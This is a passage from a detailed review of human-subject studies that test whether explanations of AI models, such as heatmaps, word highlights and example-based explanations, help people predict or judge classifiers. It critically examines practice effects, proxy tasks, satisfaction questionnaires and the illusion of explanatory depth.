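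When participants rated whether the explanations had helped them understand, though, the researchers could show neither that the groups differed nor that they were equivalent. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller test errors (r = −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was not related to test errors (r = −0.07). But participants gave their ratings after seeing their test results, so those who had done well may have credited the explanations for it.

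### Explanation or practice?

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations alone. González and colleagues object that every student predicted first without explanations and then with them. The change could therefore include the effect of practice, or of thinking about the same items twice. Fatigue could have the opposite effect and hide a real benefit.

How much people gain from practice varies between studies. In González and colleagues' experiment, people without explanations saw the network's answer after every question, yet their accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly over the session. In the pension study, the average error of people without explanations fell from 3.23 years in the practice section to 2.87 in the test. With useful explanations, it fell from 2.95 to 2.52. A before-and-after comparison of only the group with explanations would have made the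 whole improvement of 0.43 years look like an effect of the explanations, although people without them improved by 0.36. Both improvements may be partly due to the test section's different cases and bonus payments.

Hase and Bansal's results offer some evidence against a large practice effect. Practice should help most in the forward test, where students studied the 16 examples a second time, but scores there changed by only 0.2 points on average across the five methods. In the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five methods, by an average of 6 points, which could mean that explanations help in general or that a second attempt does.

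All the students had the same practice, so the methods can also serve as controls for each other. On income records, LIME's gain was about 8 points larger than the average of the other four methods, or roughly 1.6 standard errors. Prototype's advantage in the counterfactual test was about 4 points, less than one standard error. Practice could therefore explain most of the Prototype result but probably not all of the LIME result, although the evidence for LIME is still not firm.

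Varying the order would not fully solve the problem, because students who see the explanations first can't forget them before the other round. A better control is a separate group that goes through both rounds without explanations. The before-and-after design remains in use all the same, for instance in Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise by chance on a second attempt. The largest gains came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above average or at most 1.15 points below it, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain those gains.

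González and colleagues also object to hiding explanations during the forward test. They argue that people can't learn how a network behaves from so few examples and will instead give the answer they believe is right. Some of Hase and Bansal's students reported difficulty remembering what they had learned. Pruthi and colleagues likewise think so few differences were significant because there were few training examples.

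### Changing the model's mind without predicting it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes an experiment that let people interact with the model much more. The 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that output. They could not change what the review said about the stay, but they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We". The confidence figure updated as they typed. Over 90 minutes, participants tried about 225 versions of 30 reviews.

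Twenty of these were training reviews, in which most groups saw highlighted words after guessing. The other ten were test reviews without highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than Hase and Bansal's students.

The task also made it harder to score well by knowing the true answer. People can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time, while the two programs, a simple weighted sum of words and a neural network called BERT, were right 88% and 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to BERT's, participants who ignored BERT and guessed whether each review was fake would match its output about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, close to the 57% scored by the group without explanations.

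The next table gives results for BERT. Prediction accuracy covers all 30 reviews, because participants always guessed before seeing an explanation. The editing results come from the ten test reviews. Two groups saw highlights from a "student" model, a weighted sum of words trained to imitate BERT. Its predictions matched BERT's on 88% of reviews. One of these groups also saw the 40 words with the largest weights.

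| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted | Drop in confidence (points) | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients, another way to score words | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Student model's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Student model's weights and 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved prediction. Compared with the group that had no explanations, people who had seen the 40 words were an estimated 1.7 points worse at prediction (95% interval −6.9 to +3.6), but they lowered BERT's confidence by an extra 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9) and reversed its output on an extra 18.7% of reviews (10.8 to 26.6).

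The researchers suggest that people can learn a few associations without grasping how everything in a review combines. People can lower BERT's confidence by inserting a word they know pushes it towards "genuine", but to predict its output they have to weigh all the words in the review against each other. A forward simulation test alone would therefore have missed what these participants had learned. Similarly, listeners could describe how the 2013 music recommender worked but couldn't calculate its output. Editing is also close to the 2017 version of counterfactual simulation, since people look for the change themselves.

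The simpler program gave weaker results. Its weights were a completely faithful explanation, yet they raised prediction accuracy by only 2.3 points (−2.1 to +6.7). During training, people who could see the weights lowered the program's confidence by an extra 13.8 points. When the weights were removed, this advantage shrank to 2.9 points (−0.2 to +6.0). The researchers call it significant in their text but report a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 in their table.

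### People who know machine learning

Crowd workers and undergraduates may lack the background to use these explanations. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and analysed the answers of 42. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlighted the parts of a picture that mattered most to the networks, which detected trains and buses.

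In a counterfactual simulation task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the network's answer. In another task, they judged which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. One group saw no heatmaps, and the other six groups each saw one of three kinds, either during training only or during both training and the test. Two kinds came from popular methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The researchers drew the third, the "oracle", using simple rules to give strong hints about the right answers.

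| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| GradCAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which set the threshold at p = 0.0083. The closest was among people who chose between networks with SmoothGrad in view, who did worse than those without heatmaps (p = 0.010). With about six people in each group, only very large effects could have reached significance. By a rough calculation, the blur task needed a difference of about 21 points, even if each person's 12 answers are treated as independent. The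 study therefore can't rule out that heatmaps help experienced users by a useful amount.

An explanation that leaks the correct answer inflates scores only if people notice how to read it. When participants chose between networks, the difference between the two oracle heatmaps always revealed the correct answer, so anyone who worked out the pattern could have scored 100%. But the group that had these heatmaps during the test averaged 75.6%, and participants interpreted them in very different ways.

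Participants' descriptions of the networks suggest that heatmaps can also distract people. In the blur task, if the network had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Some GradCAM users instead described more elaborate rules, for example that the network looks for streaks of similar colour.

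## Fat content of meals: preferences that reverse between test and real task

Participants in a simulation test have to study the explanation because their only task is to predict the model's output. Someone using a model at work has their own decision to make and may barely glance at the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using the same pictures of meals and the same two kinds of explanation in both.

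The AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The researchers simulated the AI rather than using a real model, and made it wrong on six of the 24 meals.

One of the meals was a cake with cream cheese, and the question was whether it was more than 30% fat. The example-based explanation showed pictures of four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and people had to work out for themselves what these implied about the cake. The ingredient-based explanation listed the nuts, cream cheese and cake that the AI had recognised on the plate.

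Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake by the AI. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could discover by comparing the plate with the pictures below it. In another, it listed avocado and bacon when the plate actually had apples and beets.

### Predicting the AI and using it

In the first experiment, 183 workers on Mechanical Turk saw the explanation and true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's verdict. In the second, 102 workers judged the meals themselves without knowing the fat content. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got one kind for 12 meals and the other kind for another 12, and the AI made three mistakes in each set.

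| | Predicting, examples | Predicting, ingredients | Deciding, examples | Deciding, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 72% | about 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |

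Predictions are scored against the AI's verdict, and decisions against the meal's actual fat content. The figures marked "about" can be calculated from the others because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals.

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred examples, while people who used the AI preferred ingredient lists. But ingredient lists were worse for catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people decided correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with examples (p = 0.01). They accepted correct recommendations almost as often with examples as with ingredient lists, so the difference wasn't simply due to more scepticism of the example-based AI.

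Explanations of either kind seemed to help a little. People who saw them got 74% of the meals right, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations (p = 0.02). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the test treats about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

### How far the reversal counts against proxy tasks

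Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real decisions. The decision experiment was small. In it, 41 of 65 people (63%) preferred ingredients, and if one of them had chosen the other AI, the preference would no longer have been significant. The difference between the experiments is much clearer evidence of a reversal. 62% of people preferred examples in the proxy task and 37% did in the decision experiment, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors by a rough calculation. The researchers also repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and report the same main results, so the reversal is probably real.

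It's less clear that the change of task caused the reversal. People in the prediction experiment answered a hypothetical question about which AI they would prefer if they had to evaluate the fat content of meals. They could also already see the fat content on the screen. A list of ingredients tells someone who has to estimate fat about the meal as well as the AI, but it is much less useful to someone who already has the answer. The explanations in the decision experiment also stated the AI's verdict.

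People's preferences and trust also reversed between the two experiments. The explanations did equally well in the prediction task and did not differ significantly in overall decision accuracy, so the experiments match on the score that simulation tests normally report. The accuracy results differ only on the meals that the AI got wrong, where examples had a 15-point advantage in the decisions and none in the predictions. With three such meals per person for each explanation, the difference between those two results is about two standard errors.

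This prediction test was also poor. Participants knew the fat content and the AI was right on 18 of 24 meals, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer. They averaged 64%. They gave the true answer for about 72% of meals when the AI was right and about 60% when it was wrong, so the explanations moved their predictions by only 12 points. Balancing the items, as in the film-review study, would have removed the advantage of always giving the true answer. The explanations also stayed on the screen, so participants could work out each meal separately without learning anything general about the AI. There was no baseline without explanations, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed.

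A better test might have detected the advantage of examples that this one missed. The study compared only one pair of explanations, and researchers would need to test many on both proxy and real tasks to find out how often proxy tasks rank them correctly. The study provides good evidence against asking people during a proxy task which explanation they would like to work with, but much weaker evidence against counting their correct predictions.

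### Mental effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. People avoid hard thinking when they can, but the prediction task required it. Participants in that task rated the ingredient-based AI as slightly more demanding than the other (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said it required more thinking. On this account, they preferred the easier explanation for that reason. People making their own decisions could skip the effort. The researchers suspect that these people accepted the ingredient-based AI's recommendations without checking the list, and perhaps thought the AI was more competent because its explanations looked harder.

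This would explain why people missed more mistakes with ingredient lists. But the researchers don't report how demanding people found the explanations in the decision experiment or how long people looked at them, so we have no direct evidence that anyone skipped the lists.

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based AI and ten found it easier to understand, results closer to those of the prediction experiment than the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them, in which case thinking aloud changes what researchers are trying to observe.

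But eight out of 11 is not significantly different from an even split, and graduate students may have different preferences from crowd workers whether or not they talk. The students also differed in that many said mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they went along with the AI's mistakes more often when they had examples. Some didn't notice that the food in the four pictures differed from the food on the plate, and others thought it was similar enough. If effort were the only explanation, students who were thinking hard should have been especially good at this comparison.

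Participants' comments show that people can use the two explanations differently. One participant often judged the meal first and then used the pictures to confirm that judgment. Another went through the listed ingredients, recalled that nuts and dairy are fatty, and agreed with the AI. A third said that a list lets you "see what it's detecting but not why", but still found the lists more trustworthy.

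### What a prediction test can still establish

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that results from proxy tasks may not carry over to decisions, but they call the ability to predict an AI a "minimal requirement". They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting where they have no other information to use.

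Judging an explanation by how well people can predict the AI is reasonable if the user needs to anticipate it, as a driver does in an automated car. It is less convincing if the user sees the AI's output and only has to decide whether to believe it. Someone who notices that the AI has mistaken churros for fries has good reason to doubt its verdict, even if they could never have predicted it. In the meal experiments, explanations apparently improved decisions a little even though people predicted the AI badly. An explanation may therefore help people catch errors even if they score poorly on simulation tests.

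A prediction test is more informative when the researcher changes one property of an explanation and keeps the rest the same. Baer and colleagues varied only the accuracy of a highlight. Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed the highlight to know where to look. The highlight either covered the right stretch completely or was shifted sideways so that it overlapped the stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

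Here too the explanation stayed in view during the test, but it couldn't leak the answer, because it marked a place without indicating whether there was a peak or a valley. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's answers for 20 more:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
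| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gets 50% right, so a highlight that was 30% off target lost most of its value. The difference between highlights that were 100% and 85% on target was inconclusive. Even with a perfect highlight, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and 11 of those 23 described the wrong rule or none. Some may have been unable to put a visual pattern into words.

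These participants had little to do except use the highlight. If most of them couldn't predict the AI from the displaced versions, busy people are unlikely to learn its rule from those versions either. A success would be harder to extend to the workplace, where people may pay less attention to the highlight.

### What satisfaction questionnaires ask

Preference and trust are two of the many things researchers ask about. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues has eight statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The statements are that the user understands the explanation and that it:

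- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the tool
- is useful to the user's goals
- shows how accurate the tool is
- lets the user judge when to trust it and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish users' satisfaction with an explanation from what they call its goodness. Independent researchers judge goodness from the explanation alone, using a checklist. Users rate their satisfaction after working with the system, and their ratings depend on what they already know and what they want to do.

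To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many found it confusing. They conclude from this survey and the trial with eight volunteers that the scale is valid. Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically, which seems the fairer description. The survey showed that experts consider the statements relevant, but neither the survey nor the trial compared the scores with what users could do.

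Users also can't know the answers to some of these questions. For example, they can't judge whether an explanation is complete without knowing what it leaves out. Other statements are ambiguous. Zemla and Corral point out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a user who agrees that they understand how a tool works may mean that they can operate it.

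Baer and colleagues gave participants five statements adapted from the scale. The answers correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.65 to 0.83), so they seem to reflect much the same general impression. Their correlation with correct predictions, averaged across the groups, was at most 0.24. In the group with the least accurate highlights, which did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlights.

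The correlations were higher in the group with perfect highlights (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly near zero in the others. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, luck probably explains part of why the correlations were so weak. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the scores in those groups had standard deviations of 12.5 and 13.1. Luck would therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the variance, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence for the suggestion, because its scores varied more (a standard deviation of 17.9 points) and most of its correlations were still close to zero.

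### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of things unrelated to AI. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their own understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

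Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes. People mistake a mental picture of a device for knowledge of how it works. They assume that because they can name the main parts, they know how those parts work. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas they know when they have correctly named a capital city. They rarely practise giving explanations, so they seldom discover the limits of their knowledge. An explanation of an AI model could easily encourage the first two mistakes, since it often consists of a picture or a list of named features.

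Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among people without a technical background who were learning about a loan model. Forty took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did so online alone. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered that estimate from a starting value of 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered it by 7 percentage points for one borrower. People could also load other requests and try invented ones.

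Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The researchers explained that 1 meant knowing which facts the model used, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing the size of each effect and how the facts interact.

| Average rating | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
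| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people with a moderator got 2.85 of the eight questions right and people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's final ratings were also lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

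Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 in the online group. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied more on quick impressions and so didn't notice the gaps in their knowledge. Taking the prediction test did not lower the average rating in either group. Researchers who ask for ratings after a simulation test but before revealing the answers may therefore get ratings as inflated as those given before the test.

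The size of the final drop is hard to interpret. Six of the eight questions required participants to choose the right one of five risk ranges, and a person at level 4, who knows which facts matter most, may not know enough to do that. Some participants may have rated themselves accurately at first and then lowered their rating because "2 out of 8" sounded bad. A comparison group that received false, flattering results would have helped separate these possibilities.

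People may also lower their ratings of their own understanding without having found a specific gap in it. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis with six preregistered experiments, describes people who lowered their ratings for speedometers after trying to explain helicopters or zippers. Failing at one explanation seems to have made them more modest in general. The thesis also reports an illusion of understanding for the plots of familiar films, where earlier research had not found one. So the fall in ratings in Chromik and colleagues' study may partly reflect a loss of confidence that had little to do with the loan model. The prediction scores are better evidence that participants had learned little about the model.

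### Ratings as a measure of willingness to use a system

Ratings are still useful. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, treat perceived and actual usefulness as separate qualities and want researchers to assess both. An explanation that only seems helpful is undesirable, but people won't use a helpful one if they dislike it. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up by Buçinca and colleagues, who found a trade-off between how highly people rated an AI system and how well they performed with it.

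A rating collected for this purpose has to predict whether people will keep using the system, but it doesn't have to reflect understanding. Researchers could check its predictions by recording whether users open the explanations or switch them off when given the choice. Neither the meal experiments nor the loan study recorded this.

Ratings also depend on what people are doing when they give them. A company that asked the people in the prediction experiment which AI to install would have chosen the example-based one. But 63% of the people who used both AIs to make decisions would have preferred the other one.

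## Image classifiers: what people learn from heatmaps and prototypes

In the meal experiments, the explanations stayed on the screen while people predicted the AI's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues took the explanations away before each test. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers to learn how three image classifiers behave, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed attention and comprehension checks.

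Like Im and colleagues, Colin and colleagues used heatmaps as explanations, and they compared six ways of calculating how much each part of a picture matters. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the classifier's score drops. Saliency calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score, which gives a fine but noisy map. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps from many slightly altered copies of the picture. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, which represents the picture as a coarse grid, so its maps show broad patches. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input are variations on Saliency.

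### Learning to predict the predictor

Colin and colleagues call the participant a "meta-predictor" because they learn to predict the answers of the classifier, which is itself a predictor. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. They did this three times, so they had studied 5 examples by the first test, 10 by the second and 15 by the third. The latest five examples stayed available during each test, so participants didn't have to memorise them.

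Each participant belonged to one of three kinds of group:

- Six groups saw heatmaps during training, each from a different method.
- A baseline group saw the same pictures and answers without heatmaps.
- A control group saw uninformative heatmaps, which marked whatever stood out in the picture and took no account of the classifier.

Using separate groups avoids the practice effects that complicated Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design. The control group tests whether heatmaps help simply by making people look at the pictures more carefully. If so, uninformative heatmaps would help too.

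The researchers measure the benefit as

Utility-K = accuracy after K explained examples / accuracy after the same K examples unexplained.

On pictures of huskies and wolves, people who had studied five examples with Grad-CAM predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group. Utility-5 is the ratio of these accuracies, 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The summary score, Utility, is the area under the curve of Utility-K over the values of K, the number of examples studied. The published figures match a simpler calculation, the average accuracy over the three tests divided by the baseline group's average. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

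The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after 5, 10 and 15 examples, with the summary score in brackets.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 (1.00) | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 (1.00) | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 (1.00) |
| Uninformative heatmaps | 53.3, 61.0, 61.4 (0.95) | 72.0, 78.0, 80.2 (1.02) | 60.7, 59.2, 48.5 (0.94) |
| Saliency | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 (1.06) | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4 (1.13) | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 (1.00) |
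| Integrated Gradients | 67.4, 72.8, 73.2 (1.15) | 82.5, 82.5, 85.3 (1.11) | 59.4, 58.3, 58.3 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7, 75.3, 78.0 (1.20) | 83.0, 85.7, 86.3 (1.13) | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 (1.34) | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 (1.10) | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 71.0, 75.7, 78.1 (1.22) | 78.8, 86.1, 82.9 (1.10) | 51.0, 60.2, 55.1 (0.92) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.8, 63.3, 67.9 (1.06) | 76.5, 82.9, 79.5 (1.05) | 50.0, 57.6, 62.6 (0.95) |

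Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because each score is people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a baseline group that had no help. On the leaves, the baseline group averaged 75%, so even perfect predictions would score only 1.33, which is lower than Grad-CAM's score on the huskies and wolves.

### One easy rule, one hard rule and one failure

The researchers trained the first classifier on biased pictures, so it told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Like Hase and Bansal, they balanced the test pictures between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Participants did significantly better with heatmaps from Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) or SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) than with no heatmaps.

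The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by overall shape. It seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and leaf edges. Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) helped significantly here, although Saliency had been one of the two least useful methods on the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency's speckled maps suit veins but make a snowy background hard to recognise, while Grad-CAM's broad patches do the opposite. If so, people need some idea of what the classifier relies on to choose the best heatmap, even though the heatmap is supposed to show them that.

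The third task used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers picked two classes it often confused, kit foxes and red foxes, and again balanced its right and wrong answers. No method beat the baseline, and the differences between groups were not significant.

Colin and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group, who saw uninformative heatmaps, scored below the baseline group on two tasks and slightly above it on the third, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups. The control does show that drawing attention to the pictures isn't enough to explain Grad-CAM's 21-point advantage on the huskies and wolves.

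### How fast people learned

After five examples with Grad-CAM, people predicted the husky classifier's outputs better than the baseline group did after 15. Saliency gave no advantage after five examples but a ten-point advantage after 15.

On the leaf task, the baseline group partly caught up with the groups using the six methods, whose average lead fell from 11 points after five examples to less than 5 after 15. All six gaps depend on the same 30 or so people in the baseline group, so chance could have narrowed them all at once, but the group with uninformative heatmaps improved in the same way. The heatmaps may have mainly helped people learn from fewer examples on this task, and the advantage might have disappeared after another 15 pictures. A study that tested people only after 15 examples would have made the heatmaps look much less useful.

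These learning curves are rough. Each score comes from seven pictures and about 30 people, so a change of a few points between tests may only mean that the pictures were harder.

On the huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group was the most accurate and the fastest, taking 169 seconds in total compared with 208 to 221 for the other methods. On the leaves, people with SmoothGrad took 269 seconds and people with Grad-CAM took 155, although their average accuracies were similar, at 85% and 83%. Colin and colleagues found no general relationship between time and usefulness.

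### Does fidelity predict usefulness?

One possible reason heatmaps had failed on the foxes was low fidelity. The researchers measured fidelity with Deletion, a test that removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, most important first, and records how quickly the classifier's score falls. If a heatmap has marked the right pixels, the score should fall quickly.

Fidelity was no lower on the foxes than on the other tasks. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best Deletion results were among the least useful to people. Two other fidelity measures were no better at predicting usefulness. Colin and colleagues warn that pursuing fidelity may even make heatmaps less useful, but six methods on each task are too few to establish a negative relationship. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of fidelity because it has to replace the removed pixels with something,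 such as black, and it favours heatmap methods that use the same replacement internally.

Even if heatmaps correctly mark the region that mattered in each of 15 pictures, the person still has to work out the rule that connects them.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, also found that these measures and people's performance disagreed. They gave each of 166 information technology graduates heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which tends to trace object edges. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

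| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Best result on how many of 7 formal measures | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two heatmap methods, though only by two or three points. Satisfaction did not differ significantly, and Guided Backpropagation did best on the formal measures. The study had no group that worked without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped.

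Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps did well on formal measures. Deletion and a measure of how much of the highlighting falls on the object itself each predicted better estimates for two of the three methods. Several other measures predicted worse estimates. I would put little weight on these results, because each relationship rests on only 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for differences in how hard the classes were to judge.

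### "Where" without "what"

Colin and colleagues considered two more explanations for the failure on the foxes. One was that the heatmaps were too complicated. They measured a heatmap's complexity by how well its image file compresses. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the huskies and wolves, but the fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the rest.

The researchers favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which region affected the classifier's decision, but not which of its features mattered. If the region is the background, its location may be enough for people to guess the rule, but if it is the ears of two similar animals, they still need to know whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, width or pointedness. To test this, the researchers cut out the highlighted regions and used a program to estimate how similar the two classes looked within them. The more alike the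 regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps tended to be, and similarity was high for every method on the foxes.

They suggest that heatmaps stop being useful above some level of similarity, but their own figures include an exception. Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on the leaves, where its similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than that of any method on the foxes. The three tasks also differ in other ways. The husky classifier followed a rule that can be stated in a short sentence, while the fox classifier may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures.

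If missing "what" information were the problem, supplying it should help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tried this in *CRAFT*, using a method that finds groups of image fragments to which the network responds similarly, then shows people the fragments and a map of where each group appears. When a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", the fragments suggested that it had recognised dirt and the kind of trousers people wear to clear snow.

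CRAFT scored 1.53 on the huskies and wolves and 1.15 on the leaves, higher than any heatmap. On the foxes it scored 0.87. Perhaps the fragments still didn't show which feature of the ears or snout mattered, but the result counts against the idea that people lacked only "what" information. In a later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also considers that the fault may lie with the model, which may need to reason more like people do before anyone can understand it.

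A later study, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), did not reproduce CRAFT's success on the huskies and wolves. It followed the same procedure with 465 participants, but adapted the sets of pictures and added a new method, which blurs parts of a picture to find the regions that an important internal feature of the network depends on.

| | CRAFT, 2022 study | CRAFT, 2025 study | VisionLogic, 2025 study |
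|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.53 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Leaves (2022) or otters and beavers (2025) | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With CRAFT, people predicted 94% of the husky classifier's answers in the first study and 61% in the second. The new pictures may explain some of the difference. The first study also compared its new participants with Colin and colleagues' earlier baseline group, so the groups may have differed in more than the explanations. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best. Independent researchers would need to test both methods before anyone could rank them.

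Geng and colleagues also criticise the earlier statistical analyses for assuming that scores follow a bell curve, although many people score close to 100%. Using tests without that assumption, they found that VisionLogic did significantly better than the baseline on the huskies and wolves. On the otters and beavers, they report a significant advantage only over the two rival methods.

The fox result is the only one all three studies share, but the third study adds little to it. Its baseline group predicted 86% of the classifier's answers, compared with 60% in the original, so an explanation had much less room to improve people's predictions.

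### Judging whether the classifier is right

People often want to use a heatmap to decide whether to believe an answer they can already see. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this use with 950 participants in 19 small studies. Most of the pictures showed birds, which few participants could identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

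The study used two tasks. In the agreement task, people saw the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would score 25%. For two of the explanation methods, they also chose the species they thought the classifier had picked.

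Besides Grad-CAM, the study covered three classifiers whose designers had built the explanation into the model:

- BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the picture, draws a heatmap for each species and picks the species whose heatmap has the highest total.
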